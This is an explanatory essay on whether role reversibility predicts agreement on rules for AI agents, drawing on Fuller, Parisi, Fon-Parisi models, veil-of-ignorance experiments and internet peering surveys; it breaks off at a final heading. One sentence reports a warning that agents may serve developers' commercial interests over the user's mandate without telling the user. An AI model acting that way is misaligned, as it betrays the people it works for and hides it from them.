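# Role reversibility as a predictor of consensus on rules for AI agents

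## What role reversibility is and where the idea comes from

Role reversibility is how likely each party to an interaction is to be on the other side of the same kind of interaction later. It is high among stock traders, who may buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon, but a parent and a small child almost never trade places. Legal theorists and economists have used the idea since the 1960s to explain why some groups settle on common rules without a legislature. It also yields a prediction about agreement on rules for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as buying, browsing or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction.

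Suppose two manufacturers each run an AI agent, and the agents place orders with one another. A garbled request from the first firm's agent leads the second firm to ship the wrong parts. Neither firm has much reason to insist that the sender should always pay for such mistakes, or that the recipient should, because next month the garbled request may come from the other firm.

Suppose a company builds an agent which, while doing research for a customer, publishes a false accusation against a woman who has never used the agent. She has good reason to want a rule that makes the company compensate her even if it took reasonable care, and the company has good reason to oppose it. In the ordinary course of business, neither will end up in the other's position.

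Each of these is a rule question, a specific question that a rule must answer. The prediction is that parties who may end up on either side of an interaction should agree easily on rules for AI agents, and parties with fixed roles should not. Roles are fixed when a rule always burdens the same parties and always benefits others. Agreement here means consensus, in which parties on both sides accept the rule and show it by adopting the rule and not objecting for long. Nobody appears to have published a test of this prediction for AI agents. The prediction extends an argument that scholars made about other people, mainly medieval merchants, and that argument is more secure than the history that usually accompanies it.

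### The parties and the kinds of rule

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to use, and one company may do both. The counterparty is the person, organisation or agent on the other side of the interaction. An outsider is someone affected by the interaction who took no part in it or in making its rules. The two manufacturers are principals and each other's counterparties, and the woman is an outsider.

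A developer and a principal can have opposed interests even when they seem to be on the same side of a purchase. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, warn that agents may put the commercial interests of developers or platform operators ahead of the user's mandate, often without telling the user. They add that existing law can still hold the principal responsible, for instance for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. The roles that matter are therefore those of the people and organisations behind an agent. An agent can switch between buying and selling, but this changes nobody's incentives unless the party who bears the losses from mistakes also changes.

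Rules also take several forms, which differ in whose agreement they need. A custom is a practice people follow out of a sense of obligation. Parisi (2000), in *The Formation of Customary Law*, distinguishes custom from mere usage, such as greeting neighbours cordially, which people do regularly without thinking that social order depends on it. A technical standard is a published specification that companies follow so that their products work together, usually without anyone compelling them. A contract binds the parties who consent to it. A statute is enacted by a legislature and binds even the people who opposed it. The passage of a statute is therefore poor evidence of consensus, and wide voluntary adoption of a standard is rather better evidence.

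The two opening cases also differ in this respect. The manufacturers can write a contract. *Contracts, Condensed*, an open textbook, treats voluntary consent as the key element in creating contract duties and contrasts them with duties in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The woman has no contract with the company, so any duty it owes her must come from tort law or a statute.

### Fuller's conditions for an acceptable duty

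In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1969) asks when a duty becomes "most understandable and most acceptable" to the people it affects. He gives three conditions. First, the parties should have created the duty themselves, by voluntary agreement. Second, what each party gives should in some sense be equal in value to what the other gives. Nobody trades a book for an identical book, so the parties need a common measure for unlike goods. Third, relationships in the society should be fluid enough that I may owe you tomorrow the same duty you owe me today. Fuller insists that the duty be reversible in practice as well as in theory.

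He explains the need for reversibility with a question he takes from Rousseau. Why should I put myself in someone else's position if I can be almost sure that I will never occupy it? A rule that asks a company to imagine itself as the person its product injures has this problem. The company may still follow the rule out of conscience, but it won't do so out of concern for its own future interest.

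Fuller then concludes that a society of economic traders meets the three conditions best, an answer he calls surprising. Traders deal with each other by choice, a market supplies the measure of value, and they often change roles, "now selling, now buying." He finds nothing comparable between parent and child, husband and wife, or citizen and government. He also cites two writers with opposite politics who tied law to exchange. Friedrich Hayek thought the rule of law depended on people making rules without knowing whether they would later owe the duties or benefit from them. The Soviet jurist Evgeny Pashukanis held that legal and moral duty were products of market exchange and would vanish with it under communism.

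Traders meet all three of Fuller's conditions at once, so the trader example cannot show how much reversibility contributes to their readiness to accept duties. The opening cases have the same weakness, because the manufacturers can swap places and also chose to deal with each other, while neither is true of the woman. A fair test of the prediction needs parties who deal voluntarily but have fixed roles, such as a shopper and a large online store.

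### Parisi's merchants

Parisi took Fuller's point about why people accept duties and used it to explain how rules form. When interests conflict, people have reason to bargain strategically and to misstate which rule they prefer. A seller who expects always to sell will argue for a rule that favors sellers, however much it harms buyers. If everyone expects to hold both positions equally often, they all expect the same gains and losses from each possible rule, so each does best by supporting the rule that most benefits the group. Parisi later developed a formal model of this with Vincy Fon. In *Role-Reversibility, Stochastic Ignorance, and the Formation of Norms*, Fon and Parisi (2003) distinguish role reversibility from choice behind a veil of uncertainty, where people choose a rule before they know which role they will have.

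Parisi's example is the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*, the body of commercial rules that medieval merchants supposedly made for themselves. Travelling merchants both bought and sold, so they had little to gain from tilting a rule towards sellers when it could hurt them as buyers. *The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens, 2015) reports that some medieval towns made buyers inspect goods at the time of purchase or lose the right to sue over quality. A merchant who only sells cloth should like that rule. One who sells wool and buys cloth gains from it as a seller but loses as a buyer, and would do better to look for the rule that makes trade cheapest overall.

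But it was the towns that made this rule. That detail points to the trouble with the example.

### What historians dispute

Benson (2010) gives the traditional account of the law merchant, describing it as customary law that was "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced" and that, by 1100, covered almost every commercial dealing in Europe and the Middle East. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, breaks such accounts into three claims: that the law was universal, independent of other legal orders, and based on custom. Most historians who have looked in the archives reject the account, and Dyble writes that their research has produced virtually no evidence of a universal customary law.

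The term "law merchant" gives less support to the idea of a uniform medieval commercial law than one might expect. In the Middle Ages it appears only in England, from the late thirteenth century, and refers almost entirely to special court procedures for merchants. The rules also varied from place to place. In *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005), Sachs examined the court rolls of the St. Ives fair, the most extensive surviving records of the period, and found that merchants were largely subject to local control, under commercial customs that differed between towns and fairs. Kadens gives the example of freight owed after a shipwreck. Most codes agreed that merchants owed it only on the goods that were saved, but Lübeck law alone contained two ways of calculating the amount, and the statutes of the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns, contained another.

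Lords, not merchants, chartered the fairs, appointed the officers and provided the courts. Kadens's earlier article, *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), is more moderate. It argues that distinct merchant laws and merchant custom both existed, but that the custom worked within a framework of public power and might have failed without it.

This doubtful story became the standard illustration through a chain of citations. Parisi did no archival work on the point, but cites Bruce Benson and Avner Greif's study of reputation among the Maghribi traders. According to Dyble's reconstruction, Benson's main source was the legal historian Harold Berman, who relied mostly on a 1903 prize essay by William Mitchell, then an undergraduate at Cambridge. Mitchell conceded that early medieval Europe had no strictly uniform mercantile law.

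For role reversibility, it matters whether merchants really changed places and whether those who did came to agree, not whether there was uniformity across Europe. Kadens's evidence weighs against the first for much of the period. Before about 1150, a trader with foreign goods mostly sold them straight to consumers, and someone who bought silk for his own use was not going to sell it in turn. Even at the great fairs that followed, local people far outnumbered international merchants, and the merchants sold silks and spices to nobles and religious houses as well as to other traders.

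Some traders did switch roles. Flemish merchants at thirteenth-century English fairs bought wool from the English and sold them cloth, so if role reversal produces common rules, it should have done so here. But Kadens reports that the Flemish guilds told their members to keep out of the English courts and take internal disputes to the guilds' own officer, and that guild regulations listed at length the ways Englishmen cheated, both as sellers of wool and as buyers of cloth. This evidence may be compatible with the theory, because individual merchants may have specialised in one side of the trade, and people can distrust a foreign court while agreeing about what the rule should be. Still, the example does not confirm the theory, and it may count against it.

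Merchants in many places did sell bulk goods by sample and seal bargains with a handshake or a drink, but so did people who were not merchants. It is therefore reasonable not to count the law merchant as evidence for the prediction at all. Parisi's reasoning about incentives does not depend on it, and neither does Fuller's, but both lose their best-known historical example.

### Reciprocity, repeated dealing and reversible actions

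Reciprocity means that each party's conduct depends on the other's. Fuller uses the word broadly, for the mutual dependence behind all social duties, and treats reversibility as one thing that makes such duties easier to accept. Parisi uses it for a specific mechanism in the 1969 Vienna Convention on treaties, under which a state that exempts itself from part of a treaty releases the other party from that part to the same extent. Such a constraint works well in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. Parisi points out that it does nothing when the parties want to act together but prefer different arrangements. Exchangeable roles can help in that case, because someone who will hold each position in turn has less reason to insist on the arrangement that suits one of them.

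Repeated dealing is even easier to mistake for role reversal, because traders usually have both, but each can occur without the other. A tenant may pay the same landlord every month for thirty years without ever becoming the landlord. Two motorists who collide will probably never meet again, yet each could as easily have been the one who ran into the other, and could be in a future collision. Repetition mostly explains why people keep their word. Milgrom, North and Weingast argued that traders can stay honest even if no two of them meet often, as long as each trades frequently within the community and news of bad behaviour gets around. This gives traders a reason to honour a rule about defective cloth, but it doesn't give buyers and sellers a reason to want the same rule.

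Role reversibility can also be confused with the reversibility of actions, since people who write about software often call an action reversible when someone can undo it. If a shopping agent buys the wrong shoes and the store refunds them, the purchase was reversible in that sense, but the shopper and the store have not changed places. Roles can also be reversible when the action is not. If two firms' agents disclose each other's trade secrets, nobody can take the disclosures back, although either firm could have been the one that suffered.

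### Agreement, obedience and fairness

Role reversibility is used to predict whether people will agree on a rule, but Parisi recognises that they may not obey it. A merchant may support a rule when buying and break it when selling. Parisi treats this as an enforcement problem, which the loss of reputation among other merchants may partly solve. A rule for AI agents could likewise win consensus easily and still need audits, penalties or courts.

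Agreement also doesn't make a rule fair to people who had no say in it. Parisi is willing to infer that a custom is desirable only where it developed under competition and has no serious side effects on third parties. Kadens notes that many medieval guilds tried to fix prices and limit the quantities sold. Guild members might readily agree to this, since each stood to gain at the customers' expense. The two manufacturers could similarly agree to let their agents share every customer's order history, and their ready agreement would not show whether the customers would accept it.

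## Why exchangeable roles should produce agreement

Parisi's merchants expect to buy as often as they sell, so they all have the same stake in any rule about sales. Few real parties expect such an even split. A small manufacturer's agent may send ten orders for every one it receives, so the manufacturer and its suppliers may not want the same rule about garbled orders. Fon and Parisi built a small model to work this out in *Customary Law and Articulation Theories*. They wrote it about customary law and did not test it on data, so it describes what self-interested parties would do under certain assumptions.

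### A model of rescue

Their example is a rescue. One party is in trouble, and another can put any amount of effort, e, into helping. The effort leaves the helper worse off by ae² and the party in trouble better off by be, with a and b positive. Because e is squared, each extra unit of effort burdens the helper more than the last, while each unit does the same amount of good. Their combined gain is be − ae², which is largest at the efficient standard, e = b/(2a). If a is 1 and b is 10, the efficient effort is 5, which leaves the helper worse off by 25 and the other party better off by 50.

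The two manufacturers fit this pattern. A firm that receives a strange order from the other firm's agent can spend time confirming it before shipping anything, but most of the savings go to the sender. The rule would set how much checking a recipient owes.

A selfish helper would do nothing if the matter ended there. Fon and Parisi assume that the first rescue sets a precedent, and that everyone later matches whatever effort the first helper made. In each later period, a party has probability π of receiving help and probability 1 − π of having to give it, so π is the party's chance of benefiting from the rule. The party also discounts the future at a rate r per period. At r = 0.05, a benefit of 105 next year is worth 100 today. For a party that must act first, a standard of e is worth

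−ae² + (1/r)(πbe − (1 − π)ae²)

The first term is the cost of the rescue it must perform now. The bracket is its expected gain in each later period, and dividing by r adds up all the later periods after discounting. The value is highest at

e = πb / (2a(1 + r − π))

Now let the same party endorse a standard before anyone needs rescuing. Fon and Parisi call this articulation, after a theory in international law on which a state's statements about a rule count as well as its conduct. Stating a view costs nothing, so the first term disappears and the preferred standard becomes

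e = πb / (2a(1 − π))

The discount rate cancels out because waiting reduces future costs and benefits in the same proportion. The table gives each party's preferred standard as a percentage of the efficient one, calculated from these two formulas at r = 0.05.

| Chance of benefiting (π) | Party that must act first | Party that chooses before roles are known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 33% |
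| 0.50 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 250% | 300% |
| 0.90 | 600% | 900% |

With even odds, a party that goes first wants 91% of the efficient standard, because the cost comes today and the benefits come later. It would choose the efficient standard only if its chance of benefiting were (1 + r)/2, or 0.525. Uneven odds matter much more than going first. At this discount rate, a party whose chance of benefiting falls from 0.5 to 0.25 loses most of its interest in the rule, whether or not it goes first.

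Parties who expect to benefit most of the time have the opposite bias and want more effort than the help is worth. If two parties deal only with each other, their chances of benefiting add up to one, so a party with a 0.25 chance faces one with a 0.75 chance. If they choose a standard in advance, the first wants a third of the efficient standard and the second wants three times as much as is efficient, a ninefold gap. At 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is a little over twofold.

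When roles are completely fixed, π is zero for the party that always helps, and that party prefers to make no effort, even though the model guarantees that others will reciprocate. Fon and Parisi call reciprocity "vacuous" here because a promise of equal treatment is worth nothing to someone who will never need it.

### How uneven the odds can be

Two parties can agree on a rule that neither likes best, as long as each prefers it to the alternative. Fon and Parisi do not work out when the efficient standard meets this condition. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only their formulas.

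Suppose that without a rule, nobody helps and everyone gets zero. At the efficient standard, the benefit is always twice the cost, whatever a and b are. A party choosing before roles are known therefore gains if 2π is greater than 1 − π, so its chance of benefiting, π, must be more than one third. A party that must help first needs a chance of (1 + r)/3, or 0.35 at a discount rate of 5%. The party rescued first needs only (1 − 2r)/3, or 0.30, because it benefits before it has to help. Two parties can thus accept the efficient standard without even odds, if each expects to benefit at least about a third of the time.

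The small manufacturer and its suppliers fall well short of this if they deal only with each other. The manufacturer sends ten orders for each one it receives, so a supplier has a one-in-eleven chance of benefiting. But a rule about garbled orders would normally cover a whole trade, including the orders that the suppliers' own agents send to firms further up the chain. The chance of benefiting therefore depends on how widely a rule applies, and a party may accept a broad rule that it would reject in a contract with one customer.

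The figure of one third comes from the shape of the cost curve in this model. More generally, if following a rule costs one party C and gives the other B, a party choosing in advance gains when its chance of benefiting is above C/(B + C). A party that must act first needs (1 + r) times as much. A precaution that costs 10 and saves 100 is worth accepting for a party that benefits one time in ten, while one that costs 90 and saves 100 requires a chance of 0.47. So the prediction should hold best where a rule costs almost as much as it saves, and be weakest for rules that cost little to follow and prevent large losses, since parties with nearly fixed roles may accept those too.

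A standard that both parties would accept can still be hard to agree on. In the example where a is 1 and b is 10, a party with a 0.35 chance of benefiting expects to gain 1.25 per period from the efficient standard. It would gain 4.7 from its own favourite, which is a little over half as demanding. It therefore has reason to hold out for something closer to its favourite, and the other side has reason to resist. When the chance of benefiting is between one third and one half, the model allows agreement but leaves plenty to bargain over. The parties want almost the same standard from the start only when the odds are close to even.

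One side may also do well without a new agreement if existing law already gives it most of what it wants. It will then compare any new rule with existing law, and may reject one that would be better for it than having no rule.

### Larger groups, doubt and delay

Fon and Parisi extend the model to a group of N parties in which two meet in each period and the rest look on. They divide the expected future gains by N, so a larger N has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Applied to the calculation above, this raises the first mover's threshold to (1 + rN)/3. At a discount rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.5 for ten parties and 0.67 for twenty. For forty it reaches 1, so nobody would act first unless certain of receiving help from then on.

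Fon and Parisi's printed formula wrongly uses 1/N as each party's chance of taking part in a rescue. The correct figure is 2/N, because each party has a 1/N chance of being the rescuer and a 1/N chance of needing rescue. Their formula therefore gives a threshold of 0.367 for two parties, while their own two-party model gives 0.35. The corrected threshold is (1 + rN/2)/3, which doubles the number of parties needed to reach any given level but doesn't change the direction of the effect.

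Group size doesn't change the preferred standard or the one-third threshold for a party that chooses before roles are known. It does reduce the total gain, perhaps so much that joining the discussion isn't worth the trouble.

Fon and Parisi think the result for first movers explains why efficient customs tend to develop in small, close-knit communities. In the model, though, N really measures how long a party waits for its next turn. If a thousand firms' agents meet in pairs every day, the discount rate should be daily. A rate of 5% a year is about 0.013% a day, and the printed formula then gives a threshold of only 0.38. Frequent automated trading could therefore make a large market behave like a small one, though it would do little for people who buy infrequently, such as someone who buys a washing machine every ten years.

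Doubt about whether others will follow the rule is a greater obstacle to agreement. Fon and Parisi multiply the future benefit by β, the probability that others will do what the first party did. If β is one half, the threshold for accepting the efficient standard rises from 0.33 to 0.5 for a party choosing in advance, and from 0.35 to 0.525 for a first mover, which leaves no margin in the odds. Agreement on a rule for AI agents may therefore depend on whether anyone can verify that other people's agents comply.

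Delay also affects the standard a first mover prefers. German doctrine has generally required thirty years of practice before a custom binds in international law. If a first mover had to wait that long for others to reciprocate, its preferred standard at even odds would fall from 91% of the efficient one to 71%. The wait would not change the standard preferred by a party choosing in advance. Fon and Parisi conclude that a court should favour the standards parties endorsed beforehand over the ones they urge once a dispute has begun.

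### Conflicts that reciprocity cannot settle

Every result so far depends on the rule producing more benefit than cost. Suppose instead that a $100 loss has already happened and the only question is who bears it. One side's gain is then the other's loss, so C equals B and each party needs at least a one-half chance of benefiting. If their chances add up to one, both can meet that threshold only at exactly even odds, where they are indifferent. A party that must pay first needs a chance of 0.525, so it would refuse at even odds.

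Parisi explains that reciprocity resolves a prisoner's dilemma because tying the players' choices together leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual cheating, and both players prefer cooperation. Reciprocity doesn't help in a zero-sum conflict, where gains and losses always cancel out, because no outcome is better for both players than another.

Tying choices together also doesn't help two firms that want a common message format for their agents but favour different ones, because it leaves two outcomes in which their formats match and no way to pick between them.

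Fewer legal rules are pure transfers than appear to be. A rule that puts a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply will also reduce the number of losses, so both sides can gain from it. But when a rule mostly moves money from one side to the other, even a modest imbalance in the odds of being on each side should prevent agreement.

### Changing roles and not knowing one's role

Fon and Parisi (2008), in *Role-reversibility, stochastic ignorance, and social cooperation*, compare choosing norms under role reversibility with choosing them early, behind a veil of uncertainty. Under role reversibility, people know their present position and the odds of holding each position later. Fon and Parisi find that norms chosen behind the veil are more likely to come close to the best possible ones. In the table above, the advantage at even odds is the difference between 91% and 100%.

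Choosing a rule early removes the bias that comes from having to help first, but it doesn't reduce the bias that comes from fixed roles. In the articulation model, the parties don't know who will need help next, but they do know their own value of π. A shopper who agrees to a rule for online purchases before buying anything still knows that she will never be the store.

When roles are fixed, a veil has to hide from people who they are. The economist John Harsanyi proposed such a veil in the 1950s, imagining people choosing how to distribute income when each was equally likely to end up in any position. He argued that they would want the highest expected welfare for themselves and so would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. In the rescue model, this amounts to setting π at one half for everybody, which gives the efficient standard.

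John Rawls developed the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people behind a veil of ignorance, who do not know their class, talents or circumstances, would choose the difference principle, under which the worst-off person should be as well off as possible. Fon and Parisi read this as adding an aversion to risk. A follower of Rawls would probably want a rescuer to make more than the efficient effort, because the person in danger is likely to be the worst off.

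So Harsanyi and Rawls used much the same device, the veil of ignorance, and reached different rules. A veil can remove disagreement that comes from knowing one's own interests, but people may still disagree about how much risk to accept. And no company is behind a veil when it decides which rules for AI agents to support. Harsanyi and Rawls were asking what would be fair, whereas only the reasoning about changing roles predicts what self-interested parties will accept when they know who they are.

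### Whether people behind a veil agree

Experimenters have mostly hidden people's roles from them, which is easier than letting people exchange roles over months or years. Their results are therefore more direct evidence about the veil of ignorance than about role reversibility.

The largest body of evidence on group agreement comes from Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*. They and their colleagues ran 98 experiments, each with five students, at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students learned about four principles for distributing income:

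- maximise the lowest income, which is Rawls's principle
- maximise the average income, which is Harsanyi's
- maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum
- maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor

In the basic version, each group then discussed the principles and tried to choose one unanimously, by secret ballot. The chosen principle narrowed down the possible income distributions, and a random draw assigned each student to an income class and a cash payment. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random, which gave students a weak incentive to compromise.

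Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. All seven failures were in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly made groups vote after five minutes, while North American groups could talk as long as any member wished. About three quarters of the groups that made a choice wanted the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose Harsanyi's principle and one chose Rawls's. One student liked the guaranteed minimum because "you're not going to walk away empty." Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had predicted such a compromise in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*.

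These experiments are good evidence that small groups can agree when nobody knows what they stand to gain, but poor evidence that the veil caused the agreement. The experimenters varied the stakes, the wording and the voting rule, but they had no groups choose a principle while knowing their income classes. Five students with time to talk might have agreed even without the veil. Some also considered their real lives despite the veil, including one who expected "to be making a hell of a lot of money" after turning fifty.

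The groups also settled on different minimums. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American sites and nearly $20,000 in Poland. Separate industries might likewise each agree easily on a rule for AI agents, but their rules might be incompatible.

### Whether opposing sides come together

A second group of experiments compares people who have reasoned behind a veil with people who haven't. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked some participants to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision, and then to judge the decision in the ordinary way. One decision was whether a self-driving car should hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Participants who did the exercise were more likely than the others to favour saving the larger number.

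The same team tested whether any exercise involving probabilities would have the same effect. In a study of 735 people, those who imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger were more supportive of saving the pedestrians than those who imagined a nine in ten chance. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the chance of benefiting, and support changed in the direction the model implies. But participants only imagined the odds and had nothing at stake.

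Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for agreement between opposed sides in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*. They asked Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived just before. Some participants first imagined that they had an even chance of being either patient. Among those who did not do this exercise, 66% of participants aged 18 to 30 said yes, compared with 33% of those aged 60 or over. Among those who did, 62% of both age groups said yes.

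The gap between the sides closed, although the older group in the second condition had only 37 people. The analysis also excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check, and more people failed it after the veil exercise. With everyone included, the gap fell from 32 percentage points to 8.

Even so, 38% of each age group said no, so people disagreed even though age no longer predicted their answers. If exchangeable roles work the same way, businesses that both buy and sell through agents should not split into buyers' and sellers' camps over a rule. They may still split over something else, such as how much risk to tolerate.

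This result also complicates the prediction, because the older participants were in a fixed role. A 65-year-old will never be 25 again, yet imagining otherwise was enough to move many of them. Fuller, following Rousseau, doubted that people would put themselves in a position they were never going to occupy, but some evidently will, at least when they lose nothing by it.

### Whether agreement lasts once people know their roles

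*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the veil to AI. In five online studies, 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game with the help of an AI assistant. Some positions in the game were much more productive than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, and only some knew their own position when choosing.

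Participants who didn't know their position were more likely to favour the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times those of participants who knew. In the other studies that found an effect, the ratio ranged from 2.2 to 9.3. The fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no clear effect, so wording may have contributed to the earlier results.

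None of these results measure agreement, because each participant chose alone and the other players were bots. The later results are more useful for rules about AI agents. The researchers moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Participants who had chosen the largest harvest and then landed in a poor position mostly abandoned that choice, whether or not they had made it behind the veil. Choosing a rule before knowing one's position can therefore make support for it more durable, but apparently only for some rules.

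Iason Gabriel, one of the researchers on that project, later co-wrote a broader proposal. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that AI systems should estimate what the affected people would agree to, for instance by simulating a negotiation among them. Such estimates might help an agent act considerately, but they are not the consensus that role reversibility is supposed to predict, because the affected people have not accepted anything.

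### Groups of AI agents

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the income distribution experiment with AI agents in place of students. In their main comparison, 29 of the 33 agent groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, one chose the highest average alone, and three failed to agree. The comparison included 34 of the human groups, of which 23 chose the guaranteed minimum and seven failed to agree.

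Deck and colleagues conclude that the agents agreed more readily than people. But the seven human groups that failed to agree appear to be the Polish groups that had to vote after five minutes. Every other human group agreed, so without those seven the agents look slightly worse than people at reaching agreement.

The agents' choices also depended on details that should not matter if the veil alone produced agreement. When Deck and colleagues ran the agents in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with four of 34 in English. Of the 33 groups that used Chinese models, 14 chose Rawls's principle, which almost no human group had wanted.

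When AI agents agree, the reason may be that they are copies or close relatives of the same model, and the main comparison used only models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated policy debates in which seven judges running on small models assessed the options from assigned points of view, such as a concern for security or for simplicity. When one model played all the judges, they tended to favour the same option whatever their assigned view. Giving the judges different models reduced an index of this bunching from 70.9% to 46.1% in debates about child welfare, and from 46.0% to 22.9% in debates about housing.

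The agents in the income experiment had nothing to gain or lose, because their payments were numbers in a prompt and no principal's money depended on the outcome. Two companies' agents might quickly agree on a rule because both run on the same model, even though the companies, one always selling and the other always buying, have good reason to reject it.

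## How to score roles and agreement for a proposed rule

Testing the prediction requires two ratings, one for how reversible the parties' roles are and one for how much the parties agree. The six steps below are a proposal, not an established method, and readers may want to adjust the cut-offs.

1. State one rule question, not a whole field.
2. List everyone who would bear the rule's cost or get its benefit, including outsiders.
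3. Estimate each party's chance of benefiting (π) from how often it is on each side.
4. Take the lowest figure, because that party has the most reason to refuse.
5. Rate the roles as reversible if the lowest figure is at least one third, fixed if it is below one tenth, and mixed if it falls in between.
6. Rate agreement separately, from adoption on both sides, the time from proposal to adoption, formal objections and lawsuits.

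### Rating the roles

Liability, for example, is too broad a field to score. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls it the most contested issue in the area. Developers told Mohanty that responsibility should lie closest to where the agent acts, which usually means with the deployer. Deployers replied that developers design the guardrails and determine how people can use agents. If a bank's agent loses a customer's money, that raises at least two rule questions: whether the bank must compensate the customer, and whether the developer must then reimburse the bank. The customer has a large stake in the first question and almost none in the second, so a single score for "liability" would not fit either one.

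For step 3, suppose that a firm's agents sent 300 orders last year and received 200, and that a proposed rule makes recipients check unclear orders. The rule benefits senders, so the firm's chance of benefiting is 300 out of 500, or 0.6. A trading partner with the opposite figures has a chance of 0.4. The lower chance is 0.4, so the roles are reversible. If the rule made senders do the checking instead, the two figures would swap and the lower would still be 0.4, so with two parties the result is the same whichever role does the checking. Where records are poor, a range is better than a single number, and a range that crosses a cut-off should get both labels.

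The upper cut-off is the point in Fon and Parisi's rescue model at which a party choosing in advance accepts the efficient standard. The lower one is a matter of judgement. Parties with nearly fixed roles may still accept a precaution that imposes little burden, so a scorer should note when a rule's burden is very small.

The lowest figure may belong to an outsider, who has the most reason to refuse a rule but often cannot. If two companies agree on such a rule, a scorer should record agreement between the companies, and call it consensus only if the outsider has also accepted the rule.

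Step 3 counts only role changes that actually happen. If possible changes also counted, nearly every role would be reversible, since any shopper could open a store. Past records can mislead when a company is changing its business, so its signed contracts may be a better guide to which side it will be on.

Scores go to firms rather than their trade associations because firms pay the costs. An association may stay silent because its members disagree, or it may speak mainly for its largest members. Its filings are more useful in step 6, as evidence of formal objection.

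### Rating agreement

Agreement also has three ratings. A rule is agreed if most parties on each side follow it within two years of the first proposal and no formal objection or lawsuit about it remains open. It is not agreed if most of one side refuses it, or follows it while formally objecting or suing. Everything else is partly agreed. The two-year limit is arbitrary and suits contracts and technical standards better than statutes, which can take longer than that to reach a vote. Speed should therefore be compared only between rules of the same kind.

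The simplest way to measure adoption is to count each party once, because each can refuse. But a single company may have more at stake than thousands of others combined. If weighting parties by their stakes gives a different result, the score should show both.

### Carriers that exchange traffic

Internet carriers offer a settled example. The internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks. A network can buy transit, paying another network to connect it to the whole internet, or it can peer with another network, exchanging traffic bound for each other's customers. *An Antitrust-Informed Approach to Regulating Internet Interconnection* (Lyons, 2018) describes peering without payment as a kind of barter. It suits networks that send each other about the same amount of traffic, since metering that traffic would cost more than the resulting bill.

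The proposed rule would have each network deliver the other's traffic free of charge. The sender benefits and the recipient bears the cost of delivery, so a network's chance of benefiting is its share of the traffic sent. If both networks send the same amount, each has a chance of 0.5.

Packet Clearing House, a non-profit organisation that supports internet infrastructure, has surveyed these agreements repeatedly. Its *PCH Peering Survey 2011* (2011) covered 142,210 agreements and 4,331 networks, about 86% of the world's carriers. Only 698 of the agreements were written contracts. The other 99.51% were "handshake" agreements on commonly understood terms, such as taking reasonable care to prevent abuse. The terms were symmetric in 99.73% of cases.

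The next survey, *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Frigino, 2016), was much larger and analysed 1,935,822 agreements. Of these, 99.93% were informal and 99.98% had symmetric terms. Only 403 had asymmetric terms, for instance because one network paid the other or had to meet the other's requirements.

These totals overstate the number of separate decisions. When both parties to an agreement answered the survey, Woodcock and Frigino counted it twice, and removing the duplicates leaves about 1.46 million agreements. Many networks also join group agreements, under which every member peers with every other. One in Jakarta has more than a thousand members, enough for about half a million pairs. The sample was also voluntary. Even so, only an enormous error could turn 99.98% into a minority, so by a simple count the networks agree on the rule.

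However, the count does not weight agreements by traffic. Netflix (2014) acknowledged figures showing that its members accounted for about 30% of peak residential traffic in the United States, yet its deal with a large broadband provider would count as one agreement among more than a million. Woodcock and Frigino did not know whether asymmetric agreements carried more than their share of traffic. If agreements were weighted by traffic, the rating might be "partly agreed".

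The surveys also don't rate the roles. Two networks with symmetric terms promise each other the same thing, but one may still send ten times as much traffic as the other. The conditions that carriers set for free peering are better evidence. Nikkhah and Jordan (2022), who studied whether such conditions reflect the cost of running a network, compared the policies of the ten largest internet providers in the United States. Four set a maximum ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic, between 1.5:1 and 2:1, two asked for a general balance, and four had no such requirement.

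At a ratio of 2:1, the network that receives more has a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and at 1.5:1 it has a two-in-five chance. The strictest of these carriers refuse to peer for free at roughly the point where roles stop counting as reversible in step 5. This is probably a coincidence, because the one-third figure comes from an assumed cost curve unrelated to networks. The policies still show that several large carriers exchange traffic for free only if it is balanced, as one would expect from the theory.

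### When the traffic became one-sided

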